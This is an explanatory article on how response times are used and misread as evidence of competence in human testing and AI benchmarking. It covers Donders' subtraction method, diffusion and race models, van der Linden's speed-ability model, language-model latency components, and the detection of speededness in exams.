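# Response Timing in the Evaluation of People and AI Systems: When Speed Measures Competence and When It Misleads

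## What response times are and what people infer from them

Response time is the time between the presentation of a question or stimulus and the answer. Experimental psychologists have measured it since the nineteenth century, computer-based exams record it for each question, and analysts publish comparable figures for AI models. Examiners, employers and researchers use it to infer that a candidate is able, that an answer was a guess, or that a question was hard. Some of these conclusions are sound, but anyone drawing them has to account for the many possible causes of the same response time.

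Suppose the log of a reasoning test shows that two candidates each took 40 seconds to answer a question. One read the question in 10 seconds and worked on it for 30, because the problem was hard for them. The other used a screen reader, software that speaks the text on the screen, and listened for 30 seconds before solving the problem in 10.

Latency is the usual term for the delay before a machine's output. Some of that delay can come from outside the model, for example from network and server load. Hesitation is a pause before or during an answer, and although the word suggests doubt, a recording shows only the pause.

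The value of the 40 seconds as evidence depends on the construct, the attribute that the test's designers want to measure. Zumbo, Maddox and Care, in *Process and Product in Computer-Based Assessments*, take their definition from a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who call a construct "some postulated attribute of people" that researchers expect test performance to reflect. Reasoning ability is postulated because nobody observes it directly. If the designers score speed as well as correctness, the second candidate loses marks for listening time, which has nothing to do with reasoning. Psychometricians use the term construct-irrelevant variance for score differences caused by something other than the construct.

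The screen reader is then a confound, a factor that affects the measurement and whose effect an examiner can mistake for the attribute being measured. A proxy is a measured quantity that stands in for another attribute, whether or not anyone intended it to. If an employer ranks candidates by speed as a proxy for quick thinking, speed may also be partly a proxy for disability.

Measuring a response time more precisely does not make its interpretation more precise, though it is easy to assume that it does. A computer can log a key press to the millisecond, but as Zumbo and colleagues point out, the log cannot account for "idle time", in which a candidate may be looking at the screen, writing on scratch paper or talking to the test administrator. Questions also vary in how long they take to load.

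### The parts of a human response

The idea that a response time is the sum of the times taken by separate steps goes back to the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders. In 1850 Hermann von Helmholtz had measured how fast a frog's nerve conducts by stimulating it at two points and subtracting one delay from the other. Donders, in *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* ("The speed of mental processes", 1868), applied the same subtraction to thought. He listed twelve steps between a stimulus and a person's signal, which roughly amount to perceiving, deciding and moving. Donders wrote that nobody could determine the separate times of these steps from the total. After allowing for nerve conduction, he could show that the mental part took less than a tenth of a second, but not that it took any time at all.

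Donders got around this by adding a mental act to the task and measuring how much longer the response took. In the best-known version, two people sat in front of a device that traced sound on a turning cylinder. One called out a vowel and the other repeated it as fast as possible, while a tuning fork traced its vibrations alongside to mark the time. Donders ran three variants on himself in a single evening.

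| Task | Mean (ms) | Shortest (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| a: repeat a vowel known in advance | 201 | 170.5 |
| b: repeat whichever vowel comes | 284 | 237.5 |
| c: repeat one chosen vowel, stay silent for the others | 237 | 212.6 |

Task a requires only noticing a sound and making a prepared response. Task c adds recognising the vowel, and task b adds recognising it and choosing the matching response. So, on Donders's reasoning:

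- recognising = c − a = 237 − 201 = 36 ms
- choosing = b − c = 284 − 237 = 47 ms

These numbers are small and not very stable. If the shortest times are used instead of the means, recognising takes about 42 ms and choosing about 25 ms, so recognising becomes the longer stage. Donders averaged the results of the two methods and got 39 ms for recognising and 36 ms for choosing.

Other details in the paper show how much else affects such a figure. Donders took 56 ms longer when he had to recognise which of two vowels he had heard and repeat it. When five people had to signal with the right hand for red light and the left for white, the same kind of decision added 154 ms on average. Donders attributed the difference to practice, since people repeat sounds all their lives, whereas the pairing of hands with colours was arbitrary. The "decision time" therefore depended partly on how familiar the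 way of answering was. Donders was the slowest of the five, and remarked that he was twice the age of the others.

He also noticed that many people found task c difficult and answered when they should have kept silent. If this happened even once, he discarded the whole series, because he could no longer be sure the person had waited to recognise the vowel on the other trials. A response time measures something different when a person waits to be certain than when they don't, even if the two times are equal.

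Two objections to the subtraction method have lasted. Pachella (1973), in *The Interpretation of Reaction Time in Information Processing Research*, observes that an experimenter must already know the sequence of stages to design a comparison task that lacks exactly one of them, so the method measures stages the experimenter has assumed and gives little help in discovering them. The other objection concerns what the psychologist Saul Sternberg called pure insertion, the assumption that adding a stage leaves the others unchanged. Donders had made much the same complaint about Helmholtz's experiments on human subjects, which compared responses to touches at different places on the skin and assumed that the brain's share of the time stayed constant. Donders wrote that someone who enters a room by different doors to do different things there will hardly leave by a third door after exactly the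 same interval.

Pure insertion sometimes holds. Pachella describes two experiments by Howard Egeth and colleagues in which people classified letters. Some responded to every stimulus, as in task b, and others to only one kind, as in task c. In one experiment the two procedures gave very similar patterns of results, except that the task-c times were shorter. In the other, which used a somewhat different letter task, the patterns diverged sharply, so removing the choice of response had changed the rest of the processing too. Nobody could have predicted which result each experiment would give. Comparing several conditions gives a better check than comparing only two. Sternberg had people memorise a short list of characters and then decide whether a new character was on it. If each additional item adds one more comparison and changes nothing else, response time should rise in a straight line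 with the length of the list.

All this applies to laboratory tasks that last a fraction of a second and are done under instructions to hurry. Psychologists conventionally treat a response time as the minimum a person needs to answer correctly, and Pachella notes that they often discard errors and unusually fast or slow responses to preserve that interpretation. An exam candidate has no such instructions, and may spend some of the 40 seconds rereading, checking, daydreaming or being deliberately careful. Zumbo and colleagues note that Duncan Luce, whose 1986 book is still a standard work on response times, doubted that researchers could recover the underlying mental processes from the distribution of times alone. Methods such as the diffusion model, a mathematical account of how evidence builds up to a decision, use accuracy as well as time. A single total time is not enough to distinguish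 the two candidates in the example.

### The parts of a machine's delay

A language model's delay is also a sum, and its parts are easier to name. The model works in tokens, short pieces of text that are often smaller than a word, and generates its reply one token after another. To a first approximation:

total delay ≈ network and queueing time + prompt processing time + (tokens generated ÷ tokens per second) + tool time

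*Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft submitted to the body that develops internet standards, defines most of these terms. Prompt processing, or prefill, is the computation performed on the user's input before any output appears. It grows roughly in proportion to the length of the input, unless the server has saved the results for an opening passage it has already processed. Time to first token is the delay between sending a prompt and seeing the first piece of the model's reply. It includes network delay, time in the queue and prefill. Prefill accounts for most of the delay when the prompt is short and the server is quiet, but on a busy server most of it may be time spent waiting behind other people's requests.

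Pauses in the middle of a reply are no easier to interpret. Gaikwad attributes long ones to causes such as memory clean-up and the scheduling of other requests. Network buffering can also make several tokens arrive at once, followed by a pause. A user watching the text appear may think the model is hesitating over a word.

The number of tokens generated is the part of response time that depends most on the model and the question. Many of these tokens may be invisible to the user, because a reasoning model generates pieces of text called reasoning tokens before its final answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, their number can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. In one example from the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. At 20 tokens per second, that reply would take about 59 seconds to generate, and the user would wait 51 of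 them before seeing the first word. Developers can also raise or lower the amount of reasoning with an effort setting, so a fast answer may reflect a developer's choice of setting rather than an easy question.

The start of the reply is therefore ambiguous for these models. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* counts the first reasoning token as the first token if the server sends reasoning tokens to the user, and it separately measures the time to the first token of the answer. OpenAI advises developers who want text to appear sooner to ask the model for a short preamble before it reasons further. The preamble shortens the time to the first visible token but does not make the answer arrive sooner.

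Generation speed depends heavily on the hardware and software that run the model. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI services, compares firms that serve gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. In one set of measurements, it recorded 1,646.8 tokens per second from Cerebras and 472.6 from Groq. At those speeds, the same 10,000-token answer would take about 6 seconds to generate on Cerebras and 21 on Groq.

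The spread is wider over whole tasks. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, which divides the tokens used per task by each service's measured speed, gives 0.9 minutes per task for Cerebras, 3.8 for Microsoft Azure and 11.2 for Amazon Bedrock. DeepInfra comes last at 86 minutes, but some of that apparent slowness is unreliability, because 31.6% of its requests failed and Artificial Analysis counts a failed request as a speed of zero. The services also differ somewhat in quality. On a separate accuracy index, Cerebras reached 92% of the reference version's score and Bedrock 104%, and some providers gain speed by storing the model's numbers at lower precision, which can affect its answers. Even so, the twelvefold difference in time between Cerebras and Bedrock, which run the same model, is very little evidence of what the model can do.

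Tool time arises when a model acts as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps by running programs, searching the web or editing files. The harness is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together. This applies to their timing as much as to their success. Whether tool time counts depends on who is measuring. Artificial Analysis leaves it out because it wants to compare the services that run the models. A wall-clock budget, the real elapsed time an agent is allowed for a task, normally includes it. An hour of generation would be enough for about 66 average tasks from the comparison above on Cerebras, and for five on Bedrock.

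Unlike Donders, who had to infer the duration of each stage from total response times, the operator of an AI system can log the queue, the prefill, the token count and each tool call separately. Outside evaluators often see only the total time. Gaikwad therefore requires testers to state whether they timed the model alone, the service around it or the complete system with its tools, and rules out comparing these times without adjustment.

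### Four uses of timing

Timing can form part of a score. A test may award more points for faster correct answers, or a psychometrician may use response times in estimating a person's ability. These methods infer competence directly from speed. That inference is defensible only if the score's intended use requires speed, the response time reflects the ability being measured, and time and ability are related in the same way for all the people or systems compared. The second candidate's 30 seconds of listening fail at least the second requirement.

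Much more often, time serves as a limit. The time taken isn't scored, but an answer that comes too late gets no credit. If the limit had been 30 seconds, both candidates would have missed the question, one with the problem half worked out and the other having only just heard the end of it. The score sheet would show two wrong answers and no times. Speededness is the degree to which a time limit changes the scores on a test, and wall-clock budgets raise the same issue for agents.

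Examiners also use timing as evidence of how someone produced an answer. If a candidate answers two seconds after a long passage appears, the timing suggests that they did not read it. Zumbo and colleagues argue that such inferences about effort or engagement need to be validated separately from the test score. They find little discussion of slow guessing, in which a candidate stares at a question for a minute and then picks at random.

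Finally, people's response times can be used to infer how difficult a question is. Test designers look at how long candidates spend on an item, and AI researchers grade tasks by how long skilled humans need for them. Averaging over many people removes some of the chance variation in individual responses, but the average still depends on who those people are and how they work. For the question in the example, a group who read it in 10 seconds and solved it in another 10 would average 20 seconds, while an equally able group using screen readers would average 40.

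## Separating speed, ability and caution

Someone who answers a question in 40 seconds could often have answered it in 30, at a greater risk of being wrong. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes it in animals from insects to primates. The minimum time needed to answer correctly therefore depends on the error rate allowed. People of equal ability can differ in response caution, which is the amount of evidence they require before committing to an answer.

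This makes it risky to infer weak ability from slow answers. White and Kitchen (2022), in *On the Need to Improve the Way Individual Differences in Cognitive Function*, illustrate the risk with the lexical decision task, in which people judge whether a string of letters is a word. Poor word processing slows people down, but so do caution, a bias towards answering "nonword", and slow perception or key presses.

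A 2004 experiment compared adults over 65 with university students. The older adults responded more slowly, especially to uncommon words. Using a mathematical model to separate the components of the response times, the experimenters found that the two groups processed words equally well, but the older adults were more cautious and took longer to press the button. Without the model, their slower responses could have been mistaken for a decline in the ability to retrieve words from memory.

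### The diffusion model

The model in that experiment was the diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 to explain quick choices between two answers. Evidence arrives a little at a time and pushes a running total towards one answer or the other. On average the total moves towards the correct answer, but each step is partly random. When the total reaches one of two boundaries, the person gives the answer on that side. The main quantities are:

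- drift rate, v: the average amount of evidence gained per second, which is higher for abler people and easier questions
- boundary separation, a: the distance between the two boundaries, which measures response caution
- non-decision time: the time spent on everything else, such as perceiving the stimulus and pressing a key

Suppose the total starts midway between the boundaries, so that the person has no bias towards either answer, and the random part has a standard deviation of 1 after one second. Then:

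accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−av))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(av / 2)

mean response time = mean decision time + non-decision time

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. When the evidence is strong, the mean decision time is therefore close to a/2v, the distance from the starting point to a boundary divided by the drift rate. Some values:

| Drift rate v | Boundary separation a | Accuracy | Mean decision time (s) |
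|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 3.06 | 0.998 | 0.76 |

With the drift rate fixed at 1, more caution makes responses more accurate but slower, and each further increase adds more time for a smaller gain in accuracy. Moving from a = 1 to a = 2 adds half a second and 15 percentage points of accuracy, while moving from a = 2 to a = 3 adds 0.6 seconds and only 7 points. By contrast, raising the drift rate from 1 to 2 at a = 2 makes responses both faster and more accurate.

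Suppose Ana has v = 1 and a = 2, and Ben has v = 2 and a = 3.06. Both take 0.76 seconds on average to decide, because Ben gathers evidence twice as fast but waits for more of it. Ana gets about one answer in 8 wrong and Ben about one in 450. If Ben also takes 0.3 seconds longer than Ana to press the key, his average rises to 1.06 seconds, and anyone judging by speed would rank him below Ana.

Accuracy and the spread of the times help to separate these causes. The model gives Ana's decision times a standard deviation of 0.58 seconds and Ben's 0.43. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* explains that non-decision time shifts the whole distribution, so Ben's slow key press doesn't change the spread. An analyst can work out the drift rate v and boundary separation a from accuracy and spread, use them to predict the mean decision time, and subtract that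 from the observed mean to estimate non-decision time. Someone who ignored the extra 0.3 seconds and used only accuracy and the mean would put Ben's v at 1.69 instead of 2 and a at 3.61 instead of 3.06, mistaking a slow key press for a mixture of weaker ability and greater caution.

Experiments support this reading of the parameters. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, report that harder stimuli lower the quality of the evidence, while instructions to be fast or accurate change how much evidence people require. The separation isn't perfect, though. According to *The samplr package*, a description of software for modelling cognition, the trade-off between speed and accuracy comes mainly from boundary separation, but changes in non-decision time and drift rate also contribute. People told to hurry may settle for less evidence, press the key faster and take in the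 evidence differently.

Caution can hide a weakness as well as look like one. White and Kitchen describe a study in which patients with schizophrenia learned from feedback more slowly than a comparison group but almost as accurately. A diffusion model analysis showed that the patients learned less well from punishment, and that their greater caution had made up for most of the lost accuracy. Heathcote and Matzke (2022) report in *Winner Takes All!* that correlations between twins' performance, which earlier researchers had attributed to cognitive ability, more likely came from inherited response caution. Caution also matters for the Implicit Association Test, which infers bias from reaction times.

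Caution is not necessarily a fixed trait, because the best level of it depends on the rewards. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues prove that there is always a trade-off between speed and accuracy that maximises the number of correct answers per unit of time. Consider someone with a drift rate of 1 and a negligible non-decision time. If one second passes between questions, a caution level of a = 1 yields 0.59 correct answers per second, while a = 2 yields only 0.50. If the gap is five seconds, a = 2 is slightly better, at 0.153 against 0.140, because each mistake wastes a longer wait. A candidate who slows down when errors have worse consequences may simply have understood the scoring.

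### Races between answers

Heathcote and Matzke point out that the basic diffusion model wrongly predicts the same distribution of response times for correct and incorrect answers. Ratcliff's later version corrects this by letting the drift rate and starting point vary from trial to trial, but it still handles only two possible answers.

Race models give each possible answer its own running total, and the first total to reach its threshold determines the response. *The simplest complete model of choice response time* (Brown and Heathcote, 2008) proposed the linear ballistic accumulator, in which each total rises in a straight line. The randomness comes from the starting points and rates, which vary from trial to trial. The model can handle any number of alternatives.

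A higher threshold makes a cautious person more accurate because it gives the total for the correct answer, which rises faster, more time to overcome a bad start. Suppose that total starts at 0 and rises by 1.2 per second, while the total for a wrong answer happens to start at 0.4 and rises by 0.8 per second. With a threshold of 1, the wrong answer wins because its total reaches the threshold in 0.75 seconds, while the correct answer's total takes 0.83. With a threshold of 2, the correct answer wins in 1.67 seconds, while the wrong answer would take 2.

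Both kinds of model suit short decisions better than exam questions. Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Diffusion Decision Model*, say that the standard version assumes a constant rate of evidence "during the second or two" of a decision. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions*, suggest that much longer times probably involve several attempts at deciding. White and Kitchen cite later work that successfully applied the diffusion model to decisions of more than three seconds. But a candidate who spends 40 seconds reading, calculating and checking is doing something more complicated than accumulating evidence until one total reaches a boundary.

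The diffusion model is nevertheless mathematically linked to test scoring. Item response models, which most large assessments use, calculate the probability of a correct answer from a person's ability and a question's difficulty. If the drift rate equals ability minus difficulty, the accuracy formula above becomes the two-parameter logistic, a standard item response model. *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (Majumdar and Bhaktha, 2026) credits this result to Francis Tuerlinckx and Paul De Boeck. Boundary separation then corresponds to the question's discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates more able candidates from less able ones. On this interpretation, a question may discriminate well partly because people answer it carefully.

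Majumdar and Bhaktha ran simulations with a related model of their own and found that lowering the evidence threshold worsened ability estimates more than halving the test length did. Hurried answers depend more on chance, so an examiner learns less from them.

### Van der Linden's model for tests

Most psychometricians who model the times on a test use a framework that the psychometrician Wim van der Linden published in 2007. It doesn't describe how a person arrives at an answer. Instead it has one formula for correctness, another for time, and a second level that links them. Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *A Multidimensional Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Ability*, set it out. A simple version is:

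probability correct = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

log(time) = time intensity − speed + random error

Each question has a time intensity, and each person has a speed. The random error is normally distributed with a mean of zero, so log time is normal and response time is lognormal, with a long tail of slow answers.

Suppose a question has a difficulty of 0.5 and a time intensity of 3.69, the natural logarithm of 40. A candidate with an ability of 1 and a speed of 0 has a 62% chance of answering correctly and a median time of 40 seconds. A second candidate with the same ability but a speed of 0.4 has the same chance of answering correctly and a median time of 27 seconds, because exp(3.69 − 0.4) is about 27. If the random error in log time has a standard deviation of 0.5, the slower candidate's time will fall between 15 and 107 seconds on 95% of such questions, so a single time is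 weak evidence of a person's speed. Over 25 similar questions, the standard deviation of the error in the average log time falls to 0.1, which makes a speed difference of 0.4 much easier to detect.

The second level describes how speed and ability vary together across candidates, usually with a correlation. Another correlation relates the questions' difficulty to their time intensity. Suppose speed and ability correlate at −0.5, so that more able candidates tend to work more slowly. Someone one standard deviation slower than average then has an expected ability, based on speed alone, half a standard deviation above average. With a correlation of +0.5, that person's expected ability would be half a standard deviation below average, and with a correlation of zero, response times would add nothing to the estimate of ability.

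Response times can make ability scores more precise when speed and ability are correlated. At a correlation of −0.5, knowing someone's speed exactly would reduce the uncertainty about their ability, measured as variance, by a quarter. But the adjustment applies a relationship estimated from the whole group to each person. If a candidate listens to every question through a screen reader, the model treats the listening time as low speed and moves the ability estimate up or down as it would for anyone else who worked slowly, even though time and ability are related differently for that candidate.

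### The assumptions and the evidence against them

For simplicity, the model assumes that a person works at a constant speed throughout the test, apart from random variation. It also assumes conditional independence, which means that once speed and ability are known, the time spent on a question gives no further information about whether the answer is right. The reasoning, as Zhan and colleagues explain it, is that the trade-off between speed and accuracy describes what happens when one person changes speed, so if speed stays fixed, accuracy on a given set of questions should stay fixed too.

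However, people slow down for questions that interest them, hurry when time runs short, and sometimes guess quickly without trying to solve the question. Tan and Bulut (2025), in *The Value of Individual Screen Response Time in Predicting Student Test Performance*, studied the effect of these changes in speed in the 2019 round of TIMSS, an international assessment of mathematics and science. Their sample was 13,829 fourth-graders from 30 countries who had worked through interactive mathematics problems. The computer recorded the time spent on each of 17 screens, which together held 29 questions.

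Tan and Bulut compared each pupil's time on a screen with other pupils' times on the same screen, since some screens took everyone longer. They then tested how well these relative times predicted test scores. A pupil's average relative time across the screens explained 10% of the differences in scores. The pattern of screens on which the pupil was relatively slow or fast explained 34%, and the average and the pattern together explained 40%.

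The comparison favours the pattern somewhat, because Tan and Bulut used a regression to find the weights for the 17 screens that best predicted the scores. But overfitting doesn't account for the whole result, since the pattern still explained 34% when they derived the weights from one half of the pupils and applied them to the other.

Longer times went with higher scores on 11 screens and with lower scores on six, so the weights differ in sign. This is harder to reconcile with constant speed. If one fixed speed for each pupil accounted for the link between times and scores, all 17 weights should have the same sign.

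The test's time limit may explain part of this. Lower-scoring pupils tended to spend longer on the early screens and less on the later ones, and the last two screens had two of the largest positive weights. Some pupils probably hurried at the end because they were short of time, while others may have been tired or lost interest. A quarter of the sample had missing times, mostly towards the end, and Tan and Bulut had to exclude these pupils, so the 10,326 they analysed probably include too few who ran out of time.

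Other studies question conditional independence more directly. Tan and Bulut describe a study in which speed and ability were almost uncorrelated overall, yet answers that took more or less time than the model predicted differed systematically in accuracy. Another study examined 29 datasets and found no consistent relationship between extra time on a question and the chance of getting it right. In some datasets, more time helped only up to a point.

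It is less clear which assumption researchers should give up. Zhan and colleagues argue that a person may have several speeds. A non-native speaker taking a mathematics test in English may read slowly but calculate quickly, and a single speed parameter averages the two. They analysed data from 1,581 respondents to the 2012 round of PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds, and concluded that the model should allow for several speeds as well as several abilities.

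Liu and Wang (2023), in *What Can We Learn from a Semiparametric Factor Analysis of Item Responses*, defend the simpler structure of one speed factor and one ability factor. They accept that van der Linden's model often fits poorly, but attribute this to its assumptions of normal distributions and linear relationships. When they relaxed these assumptions in an analysis of 2015 PISA mathematics data, the two-factor structure fitted reasonably well. An earlier analysis of the same data had reported a weak correlation of −0.2 between speed and ability, but Liu and Wang found a strong, nonlinear relationship. A correlation near zero may therefore mean either that response times carry no information about ability or that the analyst wrongly assumed a linear relationship.

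A question's time intensity can also reflect poor writing, because badly written questions take longer to answer. *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design* (Moore, 2026) used software to check 1,230 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, school mathematics and a university database course for 19 kinds of flaw. Flaws that cause confusion, such as vague wording or unnecessary information, were associated with response times 14–29% longer. Flaws that give away the answer and structural flaws had no significant effect.

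Moore's data are observational, so the flawed questions may have differed in other ways, but the pattern appeared in all three subjects. In van der Linden's model, a confusing sentence raises a question's time intensity, just as an extra step of reasoning would. Candidates can still be compared fairly if the wording slows them all by the same proportion, but if it delays some more than others, the model may count the extra delay as slower working speed.

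### Why slower answers are sometimes better

The speed-accuracy trade-off holds within a person, but when different people are compared, the faster ones can be more accurate. In the diffusion model, slower people are more accurate when the group differs only in caution, while faster people are more accurate when it differs only in drift rate. Real groups vary in both, so the overall relationship between speed and accuracy depends on which differences matter more for the task.

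Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014), in *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving*, tested how the relationship changes with the task. They analysed data from 1,020 people aged 16 to 65 in the German trial of PIAAC, an OECD survey of adult skills. Participants worked on a laptop at home with an interviewer present and had no overall time limit. In one reading task, they had to find the latest time children should arrive at preschool. In one problem-solving task, they had to bookmark every job site in a set of simulated search results that required neither registration nor a fee.

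Goldhammer and colleagues expected opposite results in reading and problem solving. Skilled readers recognise words and follow sentences automatically, so a fast answer in reading is often a sign of skill. Problem solving requires planning and checking, which nobody can do automatically in an unfamiliar situation, so spending more time should help.

Goldhammer and colleagues estimated how the log-odds of a correct answer changed with the log of the time spent on a task, after adjusting for each person's skill and each task's difficulty. The effect was −0.61 in reading and +0.56 in problem solving. If these are natural logarithms, taking twice as long was associated with about 34% lower odds of a correct answer in reading and 47% higher odds in problem solving.

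Difficulty may account for some of this contrast. An average person had a 65% chance of success on an average reading task but only a 33% chance on an average problem-solving task. Within each domain, the effect of time became more positive as tasks became harder. An older study that Goldhammer and colleagues cite found the same pattern within a single test of reasoning with figures. Average time did not correlate with the score overall, but the correlation was negative for easy questions, zero for medium ones and positive for hard ones. The effect of time did not detectably depend on whether a reading task required people to find information, interpret it or evaluate it.

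The person's skill also mattered. For an able reader on an easy text, the effect of taking longer was −1.90, so slow answers went with much worse results. For a poor reader on a difficult text, it was +0.55, so they went with slightly better results. In the TIMSS data, longer times went with higher scores on 11 of the 17 screens among the lowest-achieving pupils but on only six among the most advanced, although many of the weights within these groups were close to zero. An examiner who rewarded speed on the same scale throughout would reward fluency in some cases and giving up early in others.

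Process models do not yet fully account for these findings. Majumdar and Bhaktha's model implies that early answers should be less accurate than late ones when a person's ability exceeds a question's difficulty, and more accurate when the question is too hard. Goldhammer and colleagues found nearly the opposite among readers. The two results are not strictly comparable, since a good reader who is slow on one text may lack knowledge that the text requires, and Goldhammer's analysis would not separate the effect of that gap from the effect of time. In mathematics data from PISA 2018, Majumdar and Bhaktha's model predicted withheld answers almost as well as van der Linden's, but they found places where their model did not account for time and accuracy.

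### What the models cannot identify

In the example, finding that Ben gathers evidence twice as fast as Ana requires their accuracy as well as their response times. Such estimates also take a good deal of data. White and Kitchen recommend at least 30 observations per condition, and note that the diffusion model works best when people make plenty of errors, but an exam usually gives each candidate one attempt at each question. The model's parameters also correlate slightly with one another, so an error in estimating caution can affect the estimate of ability.

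Drift rate also depends on more than ability. Heathcote and Matzke list arousal and attention among the things that determine it. *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* reports that people who could earn a reward became faster and more accurate. A change in caution alone cannot improve both, but a higher drift rate can, so the same person may appear more able when the stakes are higher. Jin, Yun and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent Space Accumulator Model for Response Time*, argue that people with the same level of a trait may accumulate information at different rates because of differences in thinking, emotion or attitude that the test does not record.

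Even the comparison of caution depends on a convention. Multiplying the drift rate, the boundary separation and the noise by the same number leaves every predicted time and error rate unchanged, so analysts have to fix one of the three, usually the noise. With noise of 1, Ben has a drift rate of 2 and a boundary separation of 3.06. Halving all three values, which makes his boundary separation 1.53, would give the same predictions. Either way, Ben's evidence is better than Ana's relative to the noise. But Ana's boundary separation is 2 with noise of 1, so Ben is more cautious than Ana if their noise is equal and less cautious if his is half hers. Analysts can't tell from their responses how their noise compares.

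Non-decision time combines many different delays into a single number. Researchers can't tell from the model alone whether a long non-decision time comes from arthritis, poor eyesight or a slow keyboard. They can narrow down the cause by adding a task that requires no choice, such as Donders's repetition of a vowel known in advance, to estimate how long a person takes to perceive and respond. To measure the trade-off between speed and accuracy, they can have the same person work under different instructions. Tan and Bulut describe an experiment in which people were asked to concentrate on accuracy in one condition and on both speed and accuracy in another. The experimenters then estimated how much each person's speed and ability scores changed between the two.

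## When speed is part of the skill being tested

Whether faster work deserves a higher score depends on the skill being tested. A slow typist is a worse typist, but few people would think less of a proof because it took a year to write. Test designers therefore have to decide whether speed is part of the skill before they can judge whether a time limit helps or harms the measurement.

### Speed tests, power tests and the tests in between

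The psychometrician Harold Gulliksen defined two extreme types of test in 1950. A pure speed test has too many questions to finish, all so easy that nobody gets them wrong, so the score is the number answered. A pure power test has hard questions and no time limit, so the score depends only on what people can do. In a chapter of Margolis and Feinberg's *Integrating Timing Considerations to Improve Testing Practices* (2020), Daniel Jurich describes many real exams as mixtures of the two.

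Tests often measure speed as well as ability unintentionally. Designers want a power test, but rooms and invigilators cost money, so they set a time limit, which stops some people from showing all they can do. Holmes (2025), in *Time limits and speed of working in assessments*, a report for the exams regulator in England, found no mention of speed in the official requirements for GCSEs and A levels, the main school exams at 16 and 18. Examiners set the length of these papers by precedent and rules of thumb, such as one mark per minute, and nobody appears to have tested the effect in a detailed experiment.

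Removing the time limit from a true power test should not change scores. The education researcher Andrew Porter makes this point about American state tests in Education Next's *Pencils Down?*, saying that some students will take a lot of time if they can have it but won't do any better. But whether a given exam is a power test has to be checked.

Early psychometricians thought the distinction hardly mattered because they believed speed and ability were almost perfectly correlated. In a 1923 experiment, 122 people worked on the US Army's Alpha test for the standard time, continued for the same time again, and then continued for as long as they liked, using a different colored pencil for each period. Scores at the standard limit correlated at 0.966 with scores at double time and at 0.945 with untimed scores.

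William Davidson and John Carroll explained in 1945 that this proved little, because the untimed score included every mark from the timed part and so the two were bound to correlate. They recorded finishing times separately and found them unrelated to untimed scores, while timed scores reflected both speed and ability.

### How examiners detect speededness

The simplest way to measure how much a test depends on speed is to count the questions that candidates did not reach. In 1956, Frances Swineford of the Educational Testing Service, an American test maker, published guidelines under which a test is unspeeded if virtually everyone reaches 75% of the questions and at least 80% of candidates reach the last one. Gulliksen had earlier proposed dividing the standard deviation of the number of questions left blank at the end by the standard deviation of all the marks lost to blanks or wrong answers.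 This ratio is 0 for a pure power test and 1 for a pure speed test, and Gulliksen took a value below 0.10 to mean that the test mainly measured power.

Both methods assume that people work through the questions in order and leave the rest blank when time runs out. If wrong answers carry no penalty, a sensible candidate guesses instead, and the time limit then appears not to have mattered. In 1995 Deborah Schnipke studied 7,218 people taking two sections of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. At least 97% reached three-quarters of the questions in each section. Yet on a few questions as many as 20% answered too quickly to have considered them properly, and their accuracy was close to chance.

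Rapid guesses show only part of the effect of time pressure. Polina Harik and colleagues randomly assigned candidates for a medical licensing exam to sections with different numbers of questions. Candidates with longer sections did worse on the questions that the sections had in common, even those near the beginning, apparently because they hurried from the start.

Experiments like this one, which vary the time available per question, give the most direct evidence. Lee Cronbach and W. G. Warrington suggested a measure for experiments in which the same people take two equivalent forms of a test, A and B, each with and without a limit:

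τ = 1 − (r(A timed, B untimed) × r(A untimed, B timed)) / (r(A timed, B timed) × r(A untimed, B untimed))

Here r is the correlation between two sets of scores. If both correlations in the numerator are 0.72, and the timed forms correlate at 0.80 and the untimed forms at 0.90, then τ = 1 − 0.518/0.72 = 0.28. About 28% of the reliable differences between people under one condition are not shared with the other condition. If τ is zero, the time limit does not change how people rank, apart from chance.

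A time limit can do harm even when the result is zero. If the limit lowers everyone's score by five marks, the ranking stays the same but more people fall below a fixed pass mark. Michael Kane, also writing in Margolis and Feinberg, therefore distinguishes a loss shared by the whole population from one that falls more heavily on one group. Examiners can correct a shared loss by lowering the pass mark, but they generally can't correct an uneven one that way.

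The effect of a time limit also need not be proportional to its length, because a limit does little until it forces people to leave out something useful. In one experiment with computer-simulated medical cases, cutting the standard 25 minutes to 20 made little difference to scores on most cases, but cutting it to 15 had a large effect.

### Three conditions for scoring time

Kane treats validation as checking each inference between a performance and the use someone makes of the score. Under the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish, developers should examine how far scores depend on speed and whether that suits what the test measures. These ideas from validity theory can be combined into an argument for scoring time. The argument is a synthesis, not a published rule, and has three premises:

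1. The intended use of the score requires people to do the task within a certain time.
2. The recorded time comes from the ability that the test measures.
3. Time and ability are related in the same way across the people or systems compared.

A typing test for a copying job can meet all three. The employer cares how much finished text a typist produces per hour, most of the time goes into finding and pressing keys, and everyone can copy the same passage on a familiar keyboard. The measured time should include correcting errors. Someone who types 60 words a minute takes 1 second per word. If 5% of the words contain an error that takes 10 seconds to correct, the average rises to 1.5 seconds, or 40 words a minute. A colleague who types 50 words a minute and makes errors in 1% of them averages 1.3 seconds per word, or about 46 words a minute.

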